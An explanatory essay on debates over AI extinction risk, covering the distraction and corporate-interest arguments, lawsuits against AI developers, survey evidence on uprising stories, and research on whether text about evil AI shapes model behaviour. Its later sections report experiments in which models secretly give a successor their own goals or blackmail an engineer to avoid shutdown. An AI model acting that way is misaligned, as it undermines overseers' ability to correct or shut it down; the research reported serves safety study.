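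This is a good answer to the demand that people stop talking about extinction, but it is less help in deciding how much they should talk about it. Price anticipates the objection that a rule like his could forbid almost anything, because someone can always describe a big enough disaster. He replies that we have to rely on experts, and that their estimates for AI are far from tiny. But AI experts disagree enormously, and a foundation can't use the rule to decide whether to put a tenth of its budget or nine-tenths into preventing a takeover. Present harms also have a claim to attention that doesn't depend on anyone's estimate, because the software has already wrongly flagged real defendants.

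Price argues that regulating AI properly means dealing with both kinds of risk, and that concentrating on one would be like working with a hand tied behind your back. He also quotes Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh to point out that decisions about today's systems may limit the choices people have later.

The present harms of AI and the risk of a catastrophe may not be separate subjects. In *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022) argue that existing AI can make a catastrophe more likely without any superintelligence. They borrow the idea of a risk factor, something that would not wipe out humanity itself but makes other dangers worse or weakens our ability to respond. For example, AI surveillance strengthens governments against their citizens, and a race between states to build better AI could discourage cooperation and raise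 the chance of war. They add that such a race might divert resources from addressing existential risks, the reverse of the concern that talk of a takeover draws attention away from present harms.

If they are right, even someone who cares only about extinction has a reason to fund research on surveillance and disinformation. But a campaigner against biased software gains little from a method for controlling a superintelligence. Some measures would still serve both causes, such as the outside audits that the pause letter requested. An auditor with the right to inspect a model could test it for both racial bias and attempts to avoid shutdown.

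## Do warnings of catastrophe serve the companies that build AI?

The distraction argument is about who loses when people worry about extinction. The company-interest argument is that warnings of catastrophe benefit the companies that build AI, even when a chief executive is describing the company's own product. Most businesses play down the dangers of what they sell, so critics have to explain how a company could benefit from frightening people.

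### How a frightening product could sell

Critics usually give four reasons why these warnings would help the companies. First, an executive who says that AI might kill everyone is also saying that it is extremely powerful. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026), which rejects the critics' explanation, describes the conclusion a customer may draw as "it must be smart enough for your business workflow". Second, the executive looks like the responsible person in a reckless industry. Third, lawmakers who worry about superintelligence have less time to deal with discrimination or copyright. Fourth, if lawmakers do act on superintelligence, they may demand tests and audits that a company with thousands of employees can afford and a start-up can't.

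The last part is a form of regulatory capture, in which an industry gets the rules that suit it. Critics on the left and the right suspect Anthropic of this. Noah (2026), in *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way* in the left-leaning New Republic, wants regulation but doesn't want Anthropic and OpenAI to design it. *Amodei Says, ‘Regulate Me, Please!’* (2026), in the conservative Patriot Post, asks who would benefit most from the rules Anthropic's chief executive proposes. Trent (2026), in *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee*, calls existential risk the company's marketing department and says the word "frontier" "sounds like statesmanship and functions like a moat".

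The third and fourth parts are hard to reconcile, because warnings that delay regulation can't at the same time produce regulation that shuts out competitors. A company could want both strict licences for the most advanced models and little liability for everyday ones, but each outcome would need its own evidence.

Dave Karpf, who studies political communication, makes a subtler charge in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026). He accepts that Amodei believes what he says, but objects that Amodei's September proposals all happened to benefit Anthropic, which was preparing to sell shares to the public and boasting of a potential market of 30 trillion dollars. One proposal was for AI companies to give outside evaluators desks in their offices, as bank supervisors sometimes have. Karpf replies that bank supervisors are there because the government requires it. He also asks who would pay the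 evaluators, and argues that if they earned a fifth of what the people at the next desk earned, they would sooner or later apply for a job at Anthropic.

Amodei's November essay partly answers this, since the law he proposed there would make companies admit evaluators. It doesn't settle the question of pay.

### Checking AlgorithmWatch's history

*How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* (Kayser-Bril, 2026), published by AlgorithmWatch, gives a fuller account of how the strategy might have developed. It starts in December 1953, when the heads of American cigarette companies met at the Plaza Hotel in New York. Faced with evidence that smoking was dangerous, they decided to ask for more research, and other industries copied them. Kayser-Bril argues that AI executives do something new by shifting attention from the harm their products do now to a much larger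 harm in the future.

In Kayser-Bril's account, politicians in early 2023 were busy with discrimination, deepfakes and the European Union's AI Act, which threatened the companies' profits. The two letters came out that spring, and by September the president of the European Commission was talking about extinction. He thinks it more likely that the executives saw the story working and kept telling it than that they planned it in a secret meeting.

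Readers can check parts of this against two official documents: the Executive Office of the President's *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, a White House report from October 2016, and von der Leyen's *2023 State of the Union Address*, which she gave to the European Parliament on 13 September.

| Kayser-Bril's account | What the record shows |
|---|---|
| In March 2023 executives called for a moratorium | Musk and other executives signed, but the Future of Life Institute published the letter, and most of the prominent signatories were professors |
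| American government documents, for example from 2016, never mentioned societal collapse | The White House report describes a scenario in which humans are "extinct at worst" |
| Von der Leyen repeated a letter published by the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic | She read out the whole sentence on extinction, which the Center for AI Safety had published, and credited it to "hundreds" of developers, academics and experts |
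| A few seconds later she praised America's voluntary rules | She mentioned them about 350 words later, after urging Parliament to adopt the AI Act as soon as possible |
| A few months later she pushed to weaken much of the Act | The Act became law in 2024, and the Commission proposed delaying its rules for high-risk systems in November 2025 |

Kayser-Bril is right that the official tone changed. The White House report mentions extinction but concludes that such fears "should have little impact on current policy". Seven years later, von der Leyen put extinction near the start of her remarks on AI. But the White House report also notes that influential industry leaders had recently voiced the same fear. The Commission didn't propose the AI Act until 2021, so those leaders can't have invented the fear to defend themselves against the Act.

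The speech also fits his argument poorly because von der Leyen used the warning as a reason to regulate sooner. She wanted companies to follow the Act's principles voluntarily until it came into force, which is different from letting them off. She also offered start-ups the use of Europe's supercomputers, which seems inconsistent with helping large companies shut them out.

A simpler explanation for the later delay is that the Commission wanted lighter rules because it worried about Europe falling behind America and China. Earlier in the same speech, von der Leyen announced that she had asked Mario Draghi, the former head of the European Central Bank, for a report on Europe's competitiveness.

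### The technopanic critique

Some free-market writers fear that the same warnings have the opposite effect. *The AI Technopanic and Its Effects* (Weiss-Blatt, Thierer and Barkley, 2024) defines a technopanic as an intense public, political and academic response to a new technology. It argues that extreme language leads politicians to adopt strict rules, which could prevent useful inventions. Nirit Weiss-Blatt is a communication researcher who specialises in technology journalism, and her co-authors work for think tanks that favour light regulation.

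Weiss-Blatt and her colleagues date the turning point to February 2023, when the New York Times columnist Kevin Roose published a disturbing conversation with Microsoft's Bing chatbot. The pause letter and the statement on extinction followed, and in June TIME advertised its cover story with the words "THE END OF HUMANITY". Weiss-Blatt's team also found a headline with nearly every element of the robot uprising seen in films. In January 2023 the Daily Star, a British tabloid, warned that humans could go extinct when evil robots "rise up like The Terminator".

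Some of the proposals they collected are drastic. Michael Cuenco, an editor at the journal American Affairs, wanted an indefinite ban on advanced AI in many industries. He called for a "Butlerian Jihad", after the war in the *Dune* novels in which people destroy almost all computers and robots.

Weiss-Blatt and colleagues concede that algorithms can do real harm and that many critics of AI argue calmly. But the 27-country count of news coverage contradicts their claim that existential risk "gets most of the attention", and a magazine editor's call for a jihad is very different from a law.

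### What companies and lawmakers did

The two critiques lead to different predictions. If the warnings serve the companies, those that issue them are likely to keep doing so, ask for rules they already follow, and get those rules. If the warnings cause a panic, lawmakers are likely to adopt severe rules, and the companies are likely to regret frightening them.

By November 2026, more than three years of warnings had produced neither a federal crackdown on AI in the United States nor a federal law that protected the large companies. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that in September President Trump rejected the executives' calls for regulation and described efforts to limit AI as part of a "conspiracy". He asked why they wanted rules that could drive them "into oblivion and bankruptcy". Swenson (2026), in *Advocacy groups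 sue AI giants to freeze new models*, reported in November that Congress had still not regulated the technology, but she thought the Democrats' victory in the midterm elections might change that.

California did pass a law, SB 53, which Governor Newsom signed in September 2025. It requires developers of the most powerful models to report serious safety incidents. Those with more than 500 million dollars in annual revenue must also publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks. Anthropic, which already published such plans, supported the bill, much as Karpf would expect. But smaller companies are exempt from the main requirement, to publish plans, so the law does little to keep them out of the market. It is also much milder than the critics of technopanic feared.

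AI companies' spending shows that they disagree about whether strict rules serve them. In August 2025 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped launch Leading the Future, a political fund with more than 100 million dollars to oppose strict AI rules. Anthropic later gave 20 million dollars to a group that supports regulation. Brockman would be unlikely to pay to prevent strict rules if they protected every large AI company. His donation does support a narrower complaint, that OpenAI's president funded opposition to strict rules after its chief executive had signed the statement on extinction.

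Federal lobbying disclosures can't settle the question by themselves. A company has to list the bills it lobbied on and how much it spent, but not whether it supported or opposed them.

Companies had their best opportunity to profit from caution in September 2026, when Amodei asked for an exemption from competition law that would let AI companies discuss safety. Four subscribers to AI services soon sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI division. Huamani explains that they did not object to one company slowing down by itself, but argued that an agreement among rivals to slow down would give customers less for their money. Companies in a cartel profit in the same way. But Josh Hawley, a Republican senator, said there was "no world" in which he would grant the exemption. The subscribers' lawyer, who opposed the slowdown, also found the language of extinction useful, warning that AI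 "could kill us all" if private agreements controlled its safety.

The technopanic critics' prediction has come closest to being fulfilled in the courts. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and in September asked the judge to stop it from developing new models without outside oversight, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). OpenAI then said it had paused training its most capable models until it had more safeguards. In October eight more states sued. These cases began with complaints that ChatGPT had harmed teenagers and other users, so fear of extinction can't be the whole explanation. But the eight states also want to prevent future harm by stopping OpenAI from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure that they are aligned with human values.

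### The lawsuit of November 2026

On 12 November 2026, four nonprofits went further and asked a San Francisco court to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division from developing or deploying new AI models. The plaintiffs are the consumer group Public Citizen, the Heat Initiative, the Alliance for Secure AI and the Irreplaceable Education Fund (Public Citizen, *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit to Stop Development of Advanced AI*, 2026).

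They sued under California's unfair competition law and also accuse the companies of creating a public nuisance. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists the five practices that they consider unlawful:

- letting AI systems improve themselves
- developing superintelligence or AI that matches people in general ability
- releasing systems that pose catastrophic risks
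- releasing systems that hack other people's computers
- releasing systems that can escape their developers' control

The plaintiffs rely heavily on the companies' own words. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) quotes Sam Altman saying in 2015 that AI would "most likely lead to the end of the world", but that there would be great companies in the meantime. It also cites Elon Musk on "civilization destruction" and a Google DeepMind paper on harms that could "permanently destroy humanity". It includes Amodei's estimate of a 25 per cent chance that things go "really, really badly" but omits the 75 per cent chance he gave of their going well, which Swenson includes. The plaintiffs agree with these warnings, writing, "Unfortunately, Defendants are not wrong."

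The lawsuit counts against the simplest form of the company-interest argument, that executives warn of catastrophe because it is good for business. According to CBS News' *Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers can't control their own tech* (2026), the central allegation is that the companies "knowingly" created dangerous technology. Their leaders' warnings are the obvious evidence of what they knew. A lawyer who cared only about profit would have told those leaders to stop giving warnings, yet Amodei published another long essay on the dangers 18 days after the nonprofits sued.

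But the lawsuit doesn't refute the argument. No court had ruled on it by the following day, and the companies may win. Many of the quotations date from years ago, when the speakers had little reason to expect such a case. The warnings could also have brought in more money from customers and investors than the lawsuit will cost. The plaintiffs' newest quotation, a statement in Anthropic's share prospectus that insurers might be unable to cover an AI catastrophe, is weak evidence either way, because companies selling shares have to disclose serious risks and investors can sue them if they don't.

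A strategy meant to serve a company can also backfire. To protect their sales, cigarette companies spent years casting doubt on the harms of smoking, and in 2006 an American judge used that campaign as evidence of fraud.

### Who gains, who means it and who is right

Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger who takes the risk seriously, thinks the idea of a corporate plot is clearly false, partly because people with nothing to sell are worried too. He cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics, in which more than half gave at least a 10 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. The result concerns existential risk in general, not extinction alone. Researchers may have an interest in making their field sound important, but they don't profit from rules that protect Anthropic.

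Some people have risked or given up money to warn about AI. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a promise not to criticise it, although refusing could have cost him $2 million in shares. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 because he thought it was "gambling with our lives". Alexander also says that neither Geoffrey Hinton nor Yoshua Bengio had ties to a major AI company. This is wrong about Hinton, who worked at Google until 2023, but he resigned to speak more freely, so his case still supports the argument.

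Alexander's other main evidence is the timing of the warnings. In October 2013, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed, Amodei took part in a debate with Eliezer Yudkowsky and others about the risk from superintelligence. In 2017, as an ordinary employee of OpenAI, he was already hoping that rival developers would cooperate on safety. Altman called superhuman AI probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence in February 2015, months before he helped found OpenAI.

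This is strong evidence that Amodei didn't invent his fears to sell Claude. It is weaker evidence about Altman, who was already joking that great companies would come before the end of the world. It also doesn't answer Karpf's criticism, because someone can sincerely hold a belief for years and still prefer the remedies that suit their company.

Dismissing the danger can be profitable too. Investors in AI companies often gain when lawmakers decide there is nothing to regulate. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, says he isn't worried, and Alexander points out that LeCun runs a $3 billion AI company. Anyone who rejects Amodei's warnings because he has shares in Anthropic should be just as suspicious of LeCun's reassurances.

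The company-interest argument can show who benefits from a warning, and sometimes why someone gave it, but not whether the warning is true. A burglar-alarm salesman profits from fear of burglary, and he may sincerely share that fear, perhaps because someone once broke into his own house. His customers still can't infer from either fact how many burglaries there are in their street.

A commercial benefit can still weaken a warning as evidence. People tend to believe a company that admits its product is dangerous, because they assume the admission will cost it money. If the admission attracts customers instead, that reason disappears. Amodei's estimate of 25 per cent then deserves no more weight than a similar one from any other well-informed person, and the case for taking the danger seriously has to rest on evidence that people outside the companies can check.

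## Do uprising stories change what people, governments and AI systems do?

A misleading picture of AI can still have effects if people act on it. Both sides of the debate tend to assume that uprising stories are powerful. Some fear that the films cause panic, and others hope that a frightening enough story will make governments act. Researchers have measured some effects on the public and, more recently, on AI systems, which learn from text that includes these stories. The evidence about governments is mostly statements by officials.

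### Which ideas about AI worry people?

In their British survey, Cave and colleagues asked people which ideas about AI they had heard of. They also asked them to rate how they felt about each idea, from 1 (concerned) to 10 (excited), and how likely it was to come true. The table shows the results for the four fears, where "uprising" means only that computers become more powerful than us. People count as concerned if they answered 1 to 3, and as thinking an idea likely if they answered 8 to 10.

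| Fear | Had heard of it | Concerned | Thought it likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obsolescence | 55% | 51% | 35% |
| Uprising | 44% | 45% | 30% |
| Alienation | 20% | 51% | 18% |
| Inhumanity | 13% | 38% | 12% |

Ideas about AI evidently don't need to be familiar from a famous film to worry people. Only 20 per cent had heard that people might come to prefer AI to human company, but 51 per cent were concerned about it, more than were concerned about an uprising.

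Familiarity has more to do with how likely an idea seems. Of the eight ideas in the survey, including the hopes, the four best known were also the four that the most people thought likely. Stories may make an outcome seem more probable, or people may hear more about things that are already happening. The survey had no question about which films people had seen, so its results can't show which explanation is right. Five years later, Bode et al. (2024) wrote in *Cross-cultural narratives of weaponised artificial intelligence* that researchers still knew relatively little about whether stories about AI influence what the public thinks.

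Newer polls suggest that people worry about losing control of AI roughly as much as they worry about its other effects. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) draws on a June 2025 survey of about 10,000 people in the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. Of those surveyed, 60 per cent were concerned about AI's effect on relationships and 57 per cent about its effect on jobs. Trippenbach and colleagues put concern about loss of control at around 60 per cent across various polls.

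But when the 2025 survey asked people which problems mattered most, AI came below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment. Someone who tells a pollster they are concerned about losing control of AI may not have thought about it before being asked, and may not think about it again.

Other polls show similar levels of worry about harm done by people. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll that Trippenbach and colleagues cite, 77 per cent of Americans worried that someone could use AI to stir up political chaos, and 71 per cent that it would put too many people out of work for good. In a King's College London survey covered in ITPro's *British public deeply fearful of AI* (2026), one person in five expected AI to lead to civil unrest, and two-thirds wanted close regulation of AI companies even if it slowed development.

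### Do films make people fear killer robots?

Autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a person making each decision, are a good test of whether films affect opinion. Campaigners who want to ban them deliberately call them "killer robots", and journalists have illustrated articles about them with robots from the *Terminator* films. Paul Scharre, who has written a book about these weapons, wonders in a passage quoted by ICDS (2018) how the debate would differ if James Cameron had never made the films. Scharre knows the debate well, but this is an impression, and nobody can test what would have happened without the films.

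The political scientists Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter describe in Good Authority how they surveyed a representative sample of 1,000 Americans about autonomous weapons. They also asked which films and television series people had seen from a list of hits, several of which featured killer robots. Half the sample answered the film questions first, so they had science fiction in mind when they gave their opinions. Young and Carpenter also tested whether calling the weapons "killer robots" changed people's opinions.

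Neither the name nor the order of the questions had a significant effect on the sample as a whole. But people who had seen a lot of science fiction were more likely to oppose the weapons, especially if they had just answered the questions about films. Young and Carpenter call the effect among these fans strong but give no figure for it. When people explained their fears in their own words, few mentioned science fiction.

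Fans may differ from other people in ways unrelated to films, such as by knowing more about technology. The effect of question order is better evidence because the researchers controlled the order, but it comes from only the keenest fans, a small part of the sample.

The experiment also can't easily test whether forty years of films have had an effect, because most American adults already know what a killer robot looks like, and hearing the phrase once more adds very little. The result shows only that campaigners can't frighten the public much just by using the phrase.

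A frightening name did not change opinion of autonomous weapons, but other changes in presentation do. Another political scientist, Michael Horowitz, found that support for the weapons rose when he presented them as more necessary (*building social science knowledge on public attitudes and autonomous weapons*, Duck of Minerva, 2016). Carpenter concludes that campaigners are expressing a fear people already have. She thinks the name does seem to affect how the press covers the campaign, which may be why campaigners keep it.

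### Why extinction makes a poor slogan

The paper by Trippenbach and colleagues comes from the Seismic Foundation, the agency Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations. They believe that AI could cause human extinction and want governments to act, but they argue that warning the public about extinction has not produced a lasting movement.

Trippenbach and colleagues offer three psychological reasons. People avoid thinking about their own death, and when reminded of it they tend to become defensive and hold more tightly to their existing beliefs. People also underestimate exponential growth, so the idea of AI improving itself faster and faster feels unrealistic to them. And they pay more attention to things they can connect with their own lives, but nobody has lived through an AI takeover. *The Terminator* and *The Matrix* help people imagine one, but the researchers think the films'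 killer robots and charismatic heroes leave audiences with the impression that the subject belongs with superhero villains.

As evidence, they point out that Google searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low even after the Center for AI Safety's statement and the first international summit on AI safety. Searches for "AI regulation" were near zero until late August 2025, when the press reported that Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, had killed himself after conversations with a chatbot.

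They also wrote 18 messages, three for each of six themes, and tested them on 1,063 Americans on 20 and 21 October 2025. Each person saw 15 sets of four messages and picked the most and least compelling in each set. Messages about jobs did best on average, followed by messages about children. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well, those about inequality and mental health did worse, and those about existential risk came last overall. Existential risk was last or second-last in most groups, and its best result was fourth out of six, among people aged 18 to 24.

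This is good evidence about which message to put on a leaflet with room for only one. It doesn't show that messages about extinction have no effect, because one theme would rank last even if all of them worked. People were also saying what would move them to sign a petition or contact a politician, which may not match what they would do. With only three messages per theme, one badly written message can pull down the average, as happened with mental health, where a line about an AI therapist did very poorly.

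Fear of death doesn't easily explain the result for weapons of mass destruction, which also kill people in huge numbers and which few Americans have experienced. Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that worries about global security raised the score. They face a similar difficulty with *The Day After*, a 1983 film about nuclear war, because they say it helped mobilise the public. They reply that people in 1983 had seen pictures of Hiroshima and that many remembered the Second World War. That may be right, but it suggests that people can face the thought of mass death when they find the danger believable. They acknowledge that nobody has directly tested their psychological explanations on AI messages.

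They would instead campaign about jobs, children and relationships, and use the pressure to win measures that would also help prevent a catastrophe. If a government requires safety tests before release because chatbots have harmed teenagers, it could later use the same tests to look for dangerous capabilities. Independent audits, legal liability and whistleblower protection could also serve both purposes. They would start with two groups who worry about AI and often take part in politics. "Tech-Positive Urbanites" use AI a lot and fear for their own jobs, while "World Guardians" worry more about society and future generations.

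This would use present harms to get action on existential risk, almost the reverse of what the distraction argument says campaigners do. Trippenbach and colleagues warn that politicians might stop at age limits for chatbots, which would calm the public without giving regulators any new expertise. A more encouraging example for them, though not one of a popular movement, is the lawsuits that eight American states brought against OpenAI in October 2026, which began with harm to users and went on to limits on self-improving AI.

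A longer explanation may persuade people where a slogan doesn't. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed the audience at a Harvard University science book talk that included a two-sided conversation. The median estimate of the existential risk from unimpeded development of advanced AI rose from 50 to 70 per cent. Afterwards, 96 per cent agreed that the risk should be a global priority. People who knew least about the subject beforehand changed their estimates most.

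That is a large change compared with the small effect of headlines in Hoes and Gilardi's experiments. But people who go to a talk on existential risk are unusual, and half of this audience put the risk at 50 per cent or more before the talk began. The survey also measured only what they believed that day, not whether they later acted on it.

### The Terminator conundrum

In 2016 General Paul Selva, then the second-highest-ranking officer in the American armed forces, used the phrase "Terminator conundrum" for the problem that machines might soon be able to decide to kill people, and do so, before anyone had agreed on rules for them. *For some, so-called 'Skynet Day' came too close to sci-fi* (Kellman and Bahr, 2026) quotes him describing such a weapon as "like a Terminator", with "no conscience" about what happens on the battlefield. He also wondered what America's adversaries would do with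 the technology.

Robert Work, then deputy secretary of defense, talked like Selva. Reynolds (2023), in *How science-fiction tropes shape military AI*, quotes him asking how America should respond "if our competitors go to Terminators" that decide faster than people, even if they decide badly. Lieutenant General John Shanahan, by contrast, complained in testimony to Congress that people who had not seen military AI work thought it was science fiction, and he wanted them to believe it was real.

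Reynolds thinks this way of speaking is risky. If officials describe an arms race in which the other side has Terminators, nobody will want to be without them, and building weapons faster will seem the only safe choice. Such talk also draws attention away from the less dramatic software that armies already use to process data and choose targets. Kellman and Bahr describe one example, an Israeli system called Lavender that scores people from 0 to 100 on how likely they are to be militants. Its scores can influence who is killed, though it has no body or will of its own. The Israeli military says that its analysts check the system's suggestions independently.

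These quotations show that officials talk about films, but not that films changed any decision. A general who wants to explain a legal problem to journalists may mention *The Terminator* simply because it is well known. The table lists what would help distinguish a film's influence from its use as a convenient label.

| Evidence | If the film influenced a decision | If it is only a label |
|---|---|---|
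| Timing | Officials start to worry after seeing the film | They were already worried and borrowed the name later |
| Content | Their plans guard against things that happen only in the film | Their plans deal with problems that lawyers or engineers had identified |
| Wording | Support changes when someone removes the film's name | Support stays the same |
| Exposure | Officials who know the film decide differently from similar colleagues | Their decisions don't differ |

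Selva's conundrum looks more like a label. People would ask who is responsible when a machine kills someone, and what to do if an enemy ignores the rules, even if nobody had ever made a film about robots. But Selva also asked how we would know what was in the machine's "mind", which is closer to Skynet than to a targeting program and suggests that the films may have had some influence. The wording test has been tried only on the public, and Young and Carpenter found no overall effect there.

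Researchers could look for better evidence in meeting minutes and early policy drafts. Carpenter complains in *Rethinking the Political Science Fiction Nexus* that scholars often assert a link between popular culture and global policy but rarely examine it with observational data. Carpenter interviewed leaders of the campaign against autonomous weapons and attended its main events. This is a better way to learn how people use science fiction in politics than collecting remarks from speeches.

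Even if Work was already worried about Chinese and Russian weapons, calling them Terminators could make his listeners more willing to pay for American weapons. Reynolds's warning about an arms race depends only on this weaker influence, but he doesn't measure it.

### How a language model could learn the villain's part

A language model first learns to predict the next word in an enormous amount of text. To do this well, it has to learn how different kinds of characters behave. If the operators in a story are about to switch off a computer, the next page will probably describe the computer resisting, as usually happens in such stories.

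Developers then train the model to answer as a helpful AI assistant. By then it has already processed many descriptions of what AI systems do, including *The Terminator*, reviews of it and articles by people who fear an AI takeover. If the later training doesn't cover some situation, the model may produce the behavior those texts make most likely. It could then act like a rebellious machine without hating anyone or believing that the stories are true.

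Alexander Turner, a researcher at Google DeepMind, made this argument in *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI* (2025). His example is a blog post predicting that powerful models will probably have bad goals. People who warn about loss of control could therefore contribute to the problem as much as Hollywood. Turner wanted researchers to measure the effect in existing models, compare remedies on a small scale and then persuade an AI company to try the best ones on a large scale. He told Transformer that the idea was still "pretty hypothetical".

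Models can pick up a whole character from a few clues. Owain Evans, an AI researcher, told Qureshi on the 80,000 Hours podcast that his team had trained a model on harmless facts about a person's tastes, such as a favourite composer. The facts matched Adolf Hitler, and after training the model identified itself as Hitler. But training a model on one person's tastes is very different from training it on millions of unrelated texts, a small share of which describe evil machines.

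The AI Futures Project has a stake in this question because it writes detailed scenarios about AI. In *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy*, it argues that one more story is "a drop in the ocean" beside the thousands that already exist. It adds that if the effect turned out to be serious, companies could remove such stories from their training data, which would be much easier than persuading everyone to stop writing them. That is a good reply to anyone who wants people to keep quiet about the danger, but it doesn't show that the existing stories are harmless.

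### Four models with different reading

In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), Tice, Radmard and colleagues tested the idea by training four small language models that differed mainly in the text about AI in their training data. Each model had 6.9 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, and learned from about 550 billion tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

One model learned from ordinary web text. For another, the researchers removed documents about AI and documents that described intelligent non-humans such as HAL in negative terms. This filter removed about 9 per cent of the main training data. The other two models learned from ordinary text plus about 1 per cent of extra documents written by other AI models. In one model's extra documents, AI systems misbehaved when a lot was at stake, and in the other's they behaved well. The extra documents included research papers,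 news articles, science fiction and summaries of film plots.

The researchers then told each model that it was an AI and gave it 4,174 questions with two possible answers. In one question, based on a passage from the scenario *AI 2027*, the model has to design its successor and can either make it follow the developers' goals or secretly make it follow the model's own goals. The extra documents covered situations like those in 2,671 of the questions. The other 1,503 questions came from textbooks, and the researchers wrote no documents for them.

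The table shows how often each model chose the bad answer. The last column shows the results after the researchers trained the models further to be useful and safe, as companies do, and told them to be helpful, honest and harmless.

| What the model read | Covered questions | Textbook questions | Covered questions after further training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% | 34% |
| Text with AI removed | 31% | 22% | 28% |
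| Extra documents about bad AI | 51% | 40% | 21% |
| Extra documents about good AI | 9% | 6% | 9% |

The text about AI that a model is trained on affects its answers. Adding documents about good AI cut the share of bad answers by four-fifths and also improved answers to the textbook questions. Adding them worked much better than removing all mentions of AI from the training text.

The evidence that frightening stories make models dangerous is weaker. The model trained on extra documents about bad AI chose the bad answer 51 per cent of the time, about as often as random choice would. The extra documents made no difference on the textbook questions. After further training, the model trained on them gave fewer bad answers than the model trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier to train out later.

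Timing made a big difference, though. When the researchers added the documents about bad AI only in the last 1 per cent of the initial training, the model chose the bad answer 74 per cent of the time. After further training and with the same instruction to be harmless, it still did so 43 per cent of the time, compared with 34 per cent for the model trained on ordinary text. A company that happened to put a lot of this material near the end of initial training could therefore end up with a model that chooses bad answers more often, even after further training.

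None of these comparisons isolates the effect of fiction. The filter removed news and research about AI along with stories about evil robots, and the extra documents mixed science fiction with other kinds of writing. The researchers tested stories separately, but only public-domain books they had rewritten to include a kindly AI, such as a cheerful and steadfast companion for Huckleberry Finn. These stories worked much less well than documents about specific dilemmas, possibly because most of a novel is about scenery, plot and other characters. If that is right, a model may also learn less about rebellion from a *Terminator* novel than from an article on how an AI might avoid shutdown.

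The models in these experiments were far smaller than those people use now, and answering a multiple-choice question is much easier than planning an escape. The researchers had the resources for only one training run per mixture, so chance may explain some of the smaller differences. They also left out some methods companies now use in later training, including reinforcement learning on tasks with answers a computer can check.

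### Teaching Claude with better stories

Anthropic has tried something similar on much larger models. In tests it published in 2025, models from several companies, including Claude, sometimes blackmailed an engineer in a fictional scenario to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) considered three explanations for Claude's behaviour. Anthropic's safety training might have accidentally rewarded blackmail, the behaviour might have carried over from another part of training, or the safety training might not have covered such situations, so the model fell back on what it had learned earlier.

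They now think the gap was mostly responsible. Nearly all of the safety training at the time consisted of ordinary chats, while in the tests the model could use tools and act on its own. They think Claude treated the test as the opening of a dramatic story and continued it the way such stories usually go. As evidence, the model behaved worse in one test when the AI in the scenario wasn't named Claude. The safety training had taught the model how Claude behaves, but it apparently associated AI systems in general with different behavior.

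To change those expectations, the researchers had a model write fictional stories about AI systems that follow Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave. Training on 14 million tokens of these stories reduced misbehaviour significantly, even though they were not about blackmail or the other situations in the tests. Training on a larger set cut the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent, but that set also included documents about the constitution, so the drop can't be credited to fiction alone.

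Kutasov and colleagues also found that good results on a test can be misleading. They trained a model on thousands of examples that closely resembled the tests, in which the AI always resisted temptation. Misbehaviour fell only from 22 to 15 per cent, but it fell to about 3 per cent when the AI in the examples also explained its ethical reasons. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic trained on cases like these, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test. But in situations unlike its training, it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was not trained on such cases.

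Training on conversations quite different from the test worked better. In these, a person faces an ethical dilemma and the AI gives advice. With only 3 million tokens of them, the model did as well on the tests as it had with about 85 million tokens of test-like examples, and it did better on a broader assessment. The stories may have helped for the same reason, by teaching the model about a character instead of the right answer to one kind of question. However, all these experiments used older Claude models and mostly measured behaviour in invented scenarios.

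Ars Technica simplified Anthropic's explanation in its headline, *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act “evil”* (2026). Anthropic had blamed "internet text that portrays AI as evil", which could include news, forum posts and Anthropic's own warnings as well as fiction. The headline has some basis, though, because Kutasov and colleagues write that the model "most likely" learned its expectations from science fiction.

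They didn't test that claim directly. Good stories improved Claude's behaviour, but that doesn't show what caused the problem. To find out how much the films and novels matter, someone would have to train a large model twice, once with the fiction and once without, keeping everything else the same. Tice and colleagues needed about 20,000 hours of computing on an advanced chip for each of their small models, and a model the size of Claude would need far more.

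## Have recent AI incidents borne the picture out?

Since 2023, language models have done several things that reminded reporters of stories about rebellious machines. Most of these happened in tests, where researchers had arranged much of what headlines presented as the model's own initiative. The main exception is a break-in in July 2026 that had a real victim.

### The worker GPT-4 hired

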